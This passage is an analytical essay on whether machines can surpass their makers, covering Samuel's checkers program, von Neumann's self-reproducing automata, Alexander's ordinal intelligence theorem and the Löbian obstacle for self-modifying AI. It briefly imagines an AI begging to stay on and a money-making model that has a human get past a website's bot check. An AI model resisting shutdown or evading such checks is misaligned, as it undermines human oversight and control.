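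The voltage in a transistor varies continuously but tends to settle near certain values, such as 5 volts. Lerchner accepts that this is a physical fact, but argues that someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, has to decide to treat all the voltages around 5 as a single symbol, such as a 1. He imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Under one mapping the series is a melody, under another the same melody backwards, and under a third a stream of share prices, and nothing in the device makes one reading the correct one. The mapmaker needs concepts to attach to the symbols, and in his view concepts come from experience, as the concept of red comes from seeing red things. He concludes that consciousness must exist before there can be any computation, and so can't be a product of it.

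The melody example shows that the device doesn't determine what its states stand for, but not that it lacks an organisation of its own, since the same states lead to the same successors under every key. The accounts of Chalmers and of Kanai and Ma are based on that organisation, not on what anyone takes the states to mean.

Even if Lerchner is right, his argument implies no limit on how well a machine can perform. He explains a computer's behaviour entirely by its physics. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols referred to nothing. So an autopilot can land an aircraft whatever anyone thinks its states mean. Lerchner describes highly capable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as "a highly sophisticated, non-sentient tool", so his theory allows for such a tool and gives no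 reason to think that nobody will build one.

### Does meaning need a world, or a body?

People who think that symbols get their meaning from the world predict that some machines will perform badly. In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a system can mean anything if they are connected only to other symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on indefinitely, without learning what any of them refers to. A language model trained only on text seems to be in a similar position. Supporters of embodied cognition conclude that an intelligent system must have a body and act in the physical world.

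Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree about the grounding but not about the body. By grounding they mean giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols, and by embodiment they mean being present in physical space. They divide intelligence into four abilities and ask what each requires:

- **Prediction** requires neither. Language models predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, and they can do this from the statistics of language alone.
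- **Motivation** requires grounding. To a pure predictor no situation is better than any other, so something outside the symbols has to make some of them worth aiming for.
- **Understanding causes** requires interaction. An agent has to act, observe what changes and connect the two.
- **Learning from experience** requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, and so again requires grounding.

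A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this. Programs without bodies have become superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error. Ma and Narayanan also imagine a language model that works on the internet and has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It could sell code or data processing, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever pays best. A cooperative person sets the goal and follows the model's instructions when it needs someone to transfer money or get past a website's bot check.

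Ma and Narayanan predict that a program that never interacts with anything can imitate patterns in its training data but can't generalise beyond that data. They cite evidence that language models do better when they can use tools. This shows that interaction helps, but not that a model without it can't generalise. If there is such a limit, developers already know how to raise it. A model that runs its own code and receives the test results is getting feedback from outside its symbols, so it is grounded in Ma and Narayanan's sense.

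Their argument that intelligence doesn't require a body is weaker, because it depends on how they define intelligence. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. But a machine that can't judge whether a shelf will hold a pile of books does worse in some settings, and if we judge intelligence by results, that counts against it. The imaginary money-maker also borrows a human body whenever it needs one. Still, even if intelligence did require a body, that would not keep machines below people, since engineers can put a computer in a robot. Lerchner agrees that sensors and moving parts can connect a machine's symbols to the things they refer to, and denies only that this would produce experience. He compares the robot to a weather model, which doesn't become the atmosphere when it receives live measurements. Good measurements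 should still improve the model's forecasts, however.

### Explaining a concept and failing to use it

If machines lack understanding in a way that affects their performance, we should be able to see it in their mistakes. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for mistakes that a person who understood the subject would not make. They first explain that an exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

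A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the right concept, meaning that they would also judge every other use of it correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but misjudges at least one other use of the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

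Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong in a little over a quarter of cases when recognising examples, and in 40% when producing or editing them. (The published error rate for recognising examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would correspond to guessing.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

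A follow-up test measured how often models contradict themselves by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o when the models wrote new questions, answered them and marked the answers. It went wrong in about 33% of cases, compared with about 23% for GPT-4o.

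The study's main weakness is that no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the failed rhyme is a convincing one. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would have trouble writing one, so we don't know how much smaller this gap is in people.

Tests of newer models have found similar gaps. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested whether models could work out the rules of unfamiliar physical worlds, restate them in a usable form and make predictions from them. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five runs, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. In both of its failed runs, Claude stated a rule correctly at first, then dropped or distorted it when restating the rules. Gemini's failed runs went wrong at the start,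 and GPT-5.5's went wrong later.

Other results suggest that some of these gaps can be closed. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what people in a story think with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap was large on one benchmark and at most 8.5 percentage points on another. On a third, one model applied the knowledge better than it stated it. Asking the questions differently, for instance by requesting step-by-step reasoning, recovered some of the lost performance. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested fairly small models on puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to new cases. Models often failed to apply a rule consistently, but the best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 63.5%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the previous generation.

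Inconsistency of this kind matters most in long tasks. A system that gets each step wrong 28% of the time, with nothing to catch its mistakes, will complete ten steps correctly only about 4% of the time. With an error rate of 1%, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A machine that applied its concepts as unreliably as GPT-4o did would be a poor designer of other machines, unless something checked its work. But a lack of consciousness doesn't explain the pattern of the results. Qwen3.5-27B scored six times as high as Qwen3-32B, yet Seth's theory, IIT and Lerchner's argument give no reason to think it is any more conscious.

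### Outperforming people and feeling nothing

Many philosophers would say that nobody can wrong a machine that experiences nothing, even if it outperforms people at nearly everything, because it can't suffer or enjoy anything. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine a single socket that can power either an AI that begs to stay on or a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI, even if it imitated human emotion perfectly, because they think that only living things have experiences and that switching off the AI harms no one. Their argument relies on a contested theory in which experience is fundamental and life is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. People who reject that theory might still save the baby, but they would have to take the AI's plea more seriously.

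Whether a machine is conscious matters a great deal to what we owe it, and Seth sees risks in getting this wrong either way. If we build conscious machines without realising it, we could cause enormous suffering and not recognise it. If we care for machines that feel nothing, we take attention and resources from people and animals that do feel. He also notes that the philosopher Robert Long and colleagues have suggested it might be wrong to frustrate a machine's preferences even if it isn't conscious, so consciousness may not settle what we owe it.

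A lack of consciousness would do little to limit what a machine can do to us. If an AI system empties a bank account, the money is gone whether or not the system felt anything. Consciousness could still affect what a machine tries to do, and Seth warns that a conscious machine might have interests of its own that conflict with ours. But a machine doesn't need feelings to pursue a goal. Ma and Narayanan point out that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

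## Can a machine contain more than its maker put in?

The source argument is about where a machine's abilities come from, so it applies whether or not machines are conscious. If everything in a machine came from its maker, the maker must have had it first, and the machine could at best match its maker.

### A cause as real as its effect

The principle behind the argument is much older than computers. In the third of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes held that the complete cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing. He argued that a stone can't begin to exist unless whatever produces it contains everything in the stone, either in the same form or in a higher one. He needed the principle to prove that God exists. People have an idea of an infinite being, he reasoned, and since no finite mind could be its source, an infinite being must have caused it.

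Descartes also applied the principle to machines. He wrote that if someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, we can fairly ask where they got it. They may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics closely or been clever enough to invent it, but in every case, he argued, the cause must contain all the intricacy of the idea. This is close to premise 4, that a product cannot contain more than its maker put into it.

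However, reality in Descartes's sense has only a few grades. An infinite being has more of it than a finite one, and a finite thing has more than its properties, such as its shape. A brilliant person and a dull one are both finite, so they have the same grade of reality, and a machine that outperformed its maker wouldn't violate the principle. To conclude that a machine can't be more intelligent than its maker, one must also assume that a cause has at least as much *intelligence* as its effect, which is the point in dispute. For many quantities, an effect can exceed its cause, as when a match starts a forest fire that gives off far more heat than the match does.

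Critics whose objections Descartes printed with the book raised a related problem. Like most people then, they believed that sun, rain and earth could produce flies, although none of the three is alive. Descartes answered that flies have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks, and that if they did, sun, rain and earth could not be their complete cause. The second part of this answer preserves the principle by counting more things as part of the cause. A defender of premise 4 can do the same, but the complete cause of a trained machine includes its data and computation as well as its maker, so the principle then implies nothing about the maker alone.

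### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace's version appeared in 1843, in her notes to an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note, she warned readers not to exaggerate the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

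Lovelace's claim is weaker than the source argument. Someone can know how to order an engine to do a calculation without knowing the result, which is why they would need the engine to find the Bernoulli numbers. She also expected mathematicians to see their subject differently after putting it into a form the engine could use.

Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work isn't just the growth of a seed planted by their teachers. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because machines often surprised him, usually when he had skipped a calculation or done it carelessly.

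Surprise alone is weak evidence, since a pair of dice can surprise the person who made them. Turing's explanation of the surprise is more important. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that when a mind learns a fact, it immediately knows all the consequences. This assumption is often useful but false, and anyone who makes it will see no merit in merely working out consequences. A machine that works them out correctly can give its maker a true answer that the maker didn't have.

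In 1950, Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* predicted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", although an annoyed designer could easily weaken its play. Before the decade ended, a program had beaten its designer at checkers.

### The exchange in Science

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He also thought the belief was dangerous, because people inferred from it that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

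He gave two reasons. The first was speed, since even a machine no more intelligent than its makers may work so fast that they understand what it did only long after it has finished. The second was learning, and his example was an IBM checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play, he wrote, it was markedly better than the man who had programmed it. People who had played against it found originality in its tactics and in how it weighted different features of a position.

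The programmer, Arthur Samuel, disagreed with Wiener. *Science* had published Wiener's article in May 1960 and published Samuel's refutation that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel held that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

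The man who had lost to the program insisted that it contained nothing new, but an outsider firmly disagreed. To decide who was right, we need to know what Samuel put into it.

### How the checkers program learned

The program chose its moves by looking ahead. It tried each legal move, each possible reply and so on, usually for at least three moves and never for more than twenty, and scored every position it reached. It then picked the move that led to the best score, assuming its opponent would always choose the move that was worst for the program. It couldn't look ahead to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries for a machine that considered three choices every billionth of a second.

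The score was a sum of terms. Each term measured one feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move, and a coefficient set how much that feature counted. Samuel tried two ways to improve the scores.

The first was rote learning, in which the program stored positions from its games along with the scores it had calculated for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score had also come from looking three moves ahead, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played good openings, but overall it was only a better-than-average novice.

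The second method changed the coefficients. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, and in outline it learned as follows:

1. Alpha scored the current position directly and stored the result.
2. After the next pair of moves, it worked out a score for the new position by looking ahead, and compared the two.
3. If the later score was higher, the first had probably been too low. Alpha then gave more weight to the terms that had raised the first score and less to those that had lowered it. If the later score was lower, it did the opposite.
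4. Alpha used 16 terms at a time, from a list of 38. When a term kept turning out to be of little use, Alpha replaced it with one from the reserve.
5. Beta kept the same coefficients for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's coefficients. If Alpha lost several times, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's coefficients in case it had got stuck.

The method works because scoring a position by looking ahead tends to be more accurate than scoring it directly. The program adjusted its direct scores to match its look-ahead scores, and this improved both, because the look-ahead scores were calculated from direct scores of later positions. It didn't need a stronger player to copy, and Samuel deliberately gave it no standard openings or other human advice on how to play. He reported that a program could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine play to beat the person who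 wrote it.

### Who was right?

Samuel put in the rules, the learning procedure and the list of features, but not the right coefficients, because he didn't know them. In one series of tests, many of the program's terms started with the wrong sign, so it treated strengths as weaknesses until it corrected the signs after 13 or 14 games. The finished program therefore contained corrections to what it had started with.

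Samuel wanted the program to invent its own features, but he found no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also tried and failed to define some of the concepts that experts use, so the program never had them. In these respects his program was limited by what he could put into it, but he didn't claim that every machine must be.

He was also right about the program's goal. He had fixed the sign of the term for having more pieces than the opponent. If he had reversed it, he explained, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. But a maker can lose control of a machine even after setting its goal. Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it fills the warehouses with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have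 stopped it.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly talking about different things, Samuel about whose purposes the machine served and Wiener about how well it performed. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (finished in 1963), Wiener conceded that in one sense the designer had built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the machine's new habits, he should have beaten it easily, and for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently.

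The victory was modest. Samuel was not an expert, and Wiener reports that with a little more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. In 1962 the program won a famous game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer later analysed the game, in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, and found that Nealey had turned a draw into a loss with an elementary blunder. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. The program surpassed its maker only at one game, and only if "maker" means one programmer, but that is enough to refute premise 4 as a universal rule about what people can build.

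In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's worries largely unjustified. He was commenting on a 1952 paper in which Wiener had taken a much lower view of computers, and he criticised that view too, because Wiener had mistaken difficult tasks for impossible ones.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Samuel's program improved itself but did not build other machines. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether a machine can build another machine more complicated than itself. Arthur Burks edited the book after von Neumann's death, partly from lectures von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved the things an object can do are, which is close to intelligence as performance.

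John von Neumann noticed that two contradictory conclusions can each seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for building it, so complication seems always to decrease from maker to product. But living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated than their ancestors.

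Von Neumann answered that a machine with fewer than a certain number of parts can build only machines simpler than itself, but that above this threshold a machine can build others that are equally or more complicated, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold lies in the millions if the parts are simple, such as switches and girders, but he had no good estimate. Turing made a similar suggestion in his 1950 article. He compared minds to atomic piles, in which a stray neutron causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and keeps growing if it is large enough, and he asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical".

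To show that complication need not decrease, von Neumann designed a machine that reproduces. It floats in a container with an unlimited supply of simple parts, of about a dozen kinds, and has four components:

- **The constructor, A**, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine from the parts around it, using up the tape as it goes.
- **The copier, B**, turns one tape into two identical tapes.
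- **The controller, C**, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- **The description tape**, written φ(X), describes some machine X.

The controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. It then has the constructor use one copy to build X, the machine the tape describes. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases them. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the new machine is a complete copy of the old one, including the tape, and can also reproduce.

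Together, the constructor and the copier can produce a machine as complicated as themselves, though neither can do so alone. The constructor needs a description as complicated as its product, and two copies of a tape are no more complicated than one. The combination works because the machine uses its tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, while the copier duplicates it regardless of what it describes. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

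The tape can also describe an extra device, D, which each generation builds too. Suppose an accident changes one element of the tape. If the change affects the description of A, B or C, the next generation will probably be unable to reproduce. If it affects the description of D, the next generation will have a slightly different device, D′. The copier duplicates the altered tape, so every later generation will also have D′. Von Neumann compared this to an inherited mutation.

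The design proves that a machine can build its equal and pass on unplanned changes, but not that the changes add up to improvement. Most random changes do harm, and something has to preserve the few that help, as natural selection does for living things. In a later manuscript in the same book, von Neumann listed evolution towards more efficient machines as a separate question that still needed a clearer formulation, above all of what "efficiency" means. Even so, his design removes the usual reason for believing premise 4. The builder contains a complete description of what it builds, but the description can change, and the builder doesn't have to understand it.

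### Counting bits

A present-day defender of the source argument could replace "reality" and "complication" with information, which has an exact definition. The algorithmic information in something is its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. Suppose that a program p, given an input d, produces an output y. Then

K(y) ≤ K(p, d) + c

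where K(p, d) is the information in the program and its input taken together, and c is a constant that stays the same whatever p, d and y are. The proof is short. Anyone who has the shortest description of p and d can turn it into a description of y by adding the instruction "run p on d and print the result", and c is the length of that instruction.

The bound also covers machines that build machines, and no AI system can exceed it. No machine in such a chain, however long, contains more algorithmic information than the first program and everything the chain has taken in combined, plus a constant and the few bits needed to identify the machine's generation.

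The bound is the nearest thing to premise 4 that is certainly true, but it limits information, not intelligence. (A theorem by Samuel Alexander does rank designers above their designs, but it is about a different measure.) A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, more than many useful programs, but it can't do anything. In Legg and Hutter's measure, K applies to the environments, not the agent, so an agent with very little algorithmic information can score very high.

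Chess shows how much the two quantities can differ. The rules fit on a few pages, and the rules about draws ensure that every game ends. A short program could therefore play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards to find the best move. The algorithmic information in perfect chess is no more than the length of that program. Yet no person knows how to play perfect chess, or even whether White can force a win. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games. A computer that checked a billion games every second would need about 10^103 years to check them all.

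The program's author lacks the result of the computation. K doesn't reflect this because it measures a program's length, not its running time. The widely used encryption method RSA depends on the same difference. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. The product determines the two primes, so they contain almost no algorithmic information beyond what is in the product, but RSA is secure only if nobody can work them out from it.

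This makes "put in" ambiguous. In one sense, someone who writes down the rules of chess has put in perfect play, and someone who writes down the axioms of arithmetic has put in every theorem that follows from them. Premise 4 and Samuel's slogan are then nearly true for a machine that takes in nothing from outside. But in this sense the maker has put in countless answers that the maker doesn't know and couldn't find in a lifetime, so the premise doesn't limit the machine to the maker's own ability. The source argument depends on the other sense, in which people put in only what they already know or can do, and in that sense the premise is false.

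Checkers is simple enough for computers to have solved it. In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program Chinook can no longer lose. The result follows from rules that people had known for centuries, and it didn't depend on Schaeffer's skill at the game. He called himself a poor player, and when an earlier version of Chinook played for the world championship, his only role was to relay the moves.

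AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone by playing against itself, shows that a program can gain ability from computation without solving the game. Suppose its random numbers came from a generator started from a short number called a seed, as is common, and its makers could repeat the training exactly. Then the training program, the rules and the seed completely describe the finished network, so its millions of weights contain hardly any more algorithmic information than the untrained system did. Yet training took it from playing more or less at random to playing chess far better than any person.

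A maker may also lack data that the machine later receives. The bound includes the input d, which doesn't have to come from the maker. Someone can connect a program to a telescope without knowing what the telescope will record. Samuel's program also played against people, and Wiener observed that such a machine takes part of its playing style from its opponents. A machine that keeps gathering data can keep gaining algorithmic information, and what its maker knew at the start doesn't limit how much it can gain.

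### Einstein's equations

Zitong Yang, who studies AI systems that improve themselves, gave an example from physics in March 2026. Einstein's equations of general relativity implied an expanding universe, and Einstein rejected it. In their original form, published in 1915, the equations don't allow a universe filled evenly with matter to stay the same size. Einstein was sure the universe did, so in 1917 he added a term, the cosmological constant, to hold it still. When Alexander Friedmann found solutions in 1922 in which the universe expands, Einstein at first thought Friedmann had made a mistake. Einstein accepted the expansion only around 1931, after Edwin Hubble had shown that more distant galaxies are moving away from us faster.

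The example is a good reply to the claim that a creation can't contain more than its creator knew. Einstein believed the universe was static, and his equations were a better guide to its expansion than his own judgment. The example also illustrates the role of data, because the original equations allow both an expanding and a contracting universe, and it took observations to show which one we live in.

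Einstein's case is only partly comparable to a machine's, because human physicists, first Friedmann and later Georges Lemaître, had to work out the consequences of his equations. A computer can do some of that work itself, which gives a program an advantage over a theory. But finding a consequence that its maker missed, even an important one, doesn't make a machine better at finding the next. Recursive self-improvement requires a machine that can discover ways to build a better discoverer, and Einstein's case gives no evidence about whether enough of those ways exist.

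## Is there a proof that a designer must be more intelligent than its design?

Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has proved a theorem that closely resembles premise 4. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander 2019) defines a measure of intelligence on which one machine scores higher than another if it knows the other's code and knows that the other asserts only truths. Alexander argues that a designer would normally know both things about its design, and that the result is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion. The mathematics is sound, but there is doubt about what the measure captures and whether real designers meet the conditions.

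### Programs that print programs

Alexander's scores are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on up to ω·2, and much later by ω² and ω^ω. Every set of ordinals has a smallest ordinal above all its members. But nobody can count down through the ordinals forever. Someone who starts at ω has to pick a finite number next, and even if it is a trillion, only finitely many steps remain.

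Small computer programs can stand for ordinals if all they do is print other programs:

- `End` stops without printing anything. It stands for 0.
- `Print('End')` prints the program for 0 and stops. It stands for 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the program for 1 and stops. It stands for 2.
- A program with a loop can print all of these in turn, forever. It stands for ω.
- A program that prints the looping program and stops stands for ω + 1.

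A program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints is a program that stands for an ordinal, and its own ordinal is the smallest one greater than all of theirs. Anyone can go on from ω + 1 to ω + 2 and ω + 3. Reaching ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that continues it, and reaching ω² requires writing a loop that writes such loops. Alexander conjectures that each leap of this kind takes more intelligence than the one before, because it requires pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise.

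He measures an agent's intelligence by which programs it knows to stand for ordinals. Its score is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those programs stand for. If an agent knew that the programs for 0, 1 and 2 stood for ordinals, but knew this of no others, it would score 3. If it knew this of the programs for every finite number but not of the looping program, it would score ω.

### The proof

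The agents in the theorem are highly idealised. Alexander imagines each one alone in an empty room, spending eternity listing the facts it knows. It knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, it is never wrong, and some computer program could produce its list.

Agent A "totally endorses" agent B if A knows B's code, so that A can write programs that list what B knows, and also knows that B is truthful. A must also know that a program stands for an ordinal if everything it prints does. The theorem is that A then scores higher than B. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, gives a plainer version of the proof:

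1. Suppose someone told B to spend eternity listing programs that it knows to stand for ordinals.
2. A knows B's code, so A can write a program, P, that prints exactly this list.
3. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that every program on the list stands for an ordinal.
4. A therefore knows that P stands for an ordinal too, because everything P prints does.
5. P's ordinal is the smallest one above all those on the list, and that is B's score.
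6. A's score is above every ordinal A knows, including P's, so it is above B's.

A only has to paste B's code into a short program, P, without running P, so the proof works even if A has far too little computing power to simulate B.

In a chain of machines that each totally endorse the next, each machine scores lower than the one before. The scores are ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so the chain must end. People who reject Alexander's measure have to accept this too, because the statement that such chains end isn't about intelligence. But the theorem sets no maximum length, so it would allow a machine that scores ω to start a chain of a trillion generations.

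To apply this to an intelligence explosion, Alexander must also claim that designers totally endorse their designs. A designer presumably knows the code it wrote, and one that wants an intelligent design will make sure the design believes no mathematical falsehoods. He finds the idea anticipated in a 1951 lecture by the logician Kurt Gödel, who remarked that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures", since they have only those he gave them. Gödel, however, was arguing that people can't have created mathematical objects, because there is so much about them that people don't know. In the same lecture he accepted that we build machines whose behaviour we can't predict in every detail, and explained that we make them from existing material, not out of nothing.

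### Vouching for a machine and building one

Alexander measures an agent's intelligence by everything it would work out in an eternity. A machine that solved in an afternoon what its designer would need a million years to solve could still rank below the designer, though most people would call it a superintelligence. Alexander accepts this, and says later generations might at first seem more practical, being faster and better at solving problems, although their knowledge must eventually degenerate. He compares them to the hydra in a mathematical game, which seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies if the player keeps cutting.

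Alexander's measure also leaves out action, since it counts only what an agent knows about ordinals, whereas Legg and Hutter add up the rewards an agent earns. He concedes that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what he measures. He defends the measure by arguing that climbing the ordinals takes ingenuity and that no machine can reach the top. But in the proof, the designer surpasses its design by pasting the design's code into a short program, which takes no ingenuity.

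An obvious objection is that a machine can print a copy of itself, which will have the same score. Alexander replies that the machine can't know that the copy is truthful. The logician William Reinhardt showed that an idealised machine of this kind can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so it doesn't totally endorse its copy and the theorem doesn't apply. This reply preserves the theorem, but a machine can still build its equal, even though it can't know that the copy is truthful.

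A machine can even build its superior in this way. Suppose that A is truthful and knows its own code. It builds a machine, B, that knows the rule about ordinals and starts out believing that A has this code and that everything A knows is true. Both beliefs are correct, so B will deduce only truths from them. B totally endorses A, so by Alexander's theorem B scores higher than A. A can't know that B is truthful, because then the theorem would also put A above B. B can build C by the same method, and the scores can keep rising forever. Hardly anyone would call this an intelligence explosion, since each machine adds only trust in the one before. But it shows that the theorem limits which machines a designer can know to be truthful, not which machines it can build.

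Alexander himself makes an exception for designers who collaborate. If S and T each write part of the code of a new machine, U, and keep their parts secret from each other, neither knows all of U's code, so U may outrank both. The title of his 2020 paper refers to a similar principle in biology, the Knight-Darwin Law, according to which no line of organisms can reproduce forever with only one parent in each generation. U must still rank below a single machine that built both S and T, if that machine could work out U's code and truthfulness from theirs.

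If T later showed S its part of the code, and S trusted T, S would then know U's code and truthfulness, and so would outrank U. U would be the same machine as before, and the only change would be that S had learned something from U's code.

Another objection is that a design can keep learning after it leaves its designer. Alexander answers that at any moment the design has made only finitely many observations, so we could tell the designer what they were and then compare the two. But that designer would know more than the one who built the machine. In one of his examples, an agent learns of a large ordinal from a mathematics professor it trusts. A machine that learned of the ordinal this way could rank above its original designer.

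### Do the developers of a neural network meet the conditions?

The developers of a language model have its code in the sense that the theorem requires. They have all the weights, so they could write a program that runs the network forever and prints every assertion in its output. They could do this without understanding how the network works.

Developers don't know that the network is truthful, however, and usually they know that it isn't. The theorem does not cover designs that make mistakes. When GPT-4o contradicted itself in the tests by Mancoridis and colleagues, at least one of its two answers must have been wrong. Alexander extends the theorem to designers who use random numbers, as the developers of neural networks do, but only if the designer knows that every machine the random numbers might have produced would be truthful. Unlike the ideal agents in the proof, developers also don't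 know all the consequences of what they know.

The conditions come closer to holding for a program that asserts only theorems a proof checker has accepted. A developer who trusts the checker can be confident that everything the program asserts is true. With unlimited time and perfect logic, this developer would outrank the program. A real developer has neither, and might have to learn from the program how to prove a theorem that no mathematician had proved.

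### Can a machine trust its successor?

A machine's inability to prove that its own copy can be trusted is part of a wider problem for machines that modify themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a pattern of tiles. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove the action is good, and it is considering building a successor that will follow the same rule with the same logic. It can't check every decision the successor will make, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. This amounts to a proof that its own logic is sound.

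A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains it, a proof system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove the statement φ. To see why, suppose that T proves the quoted sentence. Logicians can construct a sentence, S, that is equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ is true".

1. If T proved S, it could also prove that it had done so, since it can check proofs. Together with S, this would give a proof of φ.
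2. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves φ".
3. T trusts itself about φ, so it also proves "if T proves S, then φ is true".
4. But that is equivalent to S. So T proves S, and therefore, by the reasoning in step 1, it proves φ.

If T proved "if T proves S, then S is true" for every statement S, it would prove every statement, including that 0 = 1. The machine could give its successor a weaker logic that it can prove sound. The successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker logic, and the line would decline much as Alexander's chain does. Writers on AI call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

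Several proposals try to get round this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the successor could be allowed to find proofs but not to act, which for a self-modifying machine might mean putting some of its code off limits. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and offers two that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it encounters better arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such a reasoner, because it never claims to have proved anything.

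In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They consider an agent that chooses whatever has the best expected results, in a world where rewards depend on what agents do and not on how they think. In the simplest version, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent chooses its actions for every situation at once, so it never has to trust a later self. For an agent that decides case by case, they prove a similar result by assuming that its separate decisions will fit together, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They then look for weaker assumptions, and present all their results as preliminary sketches.

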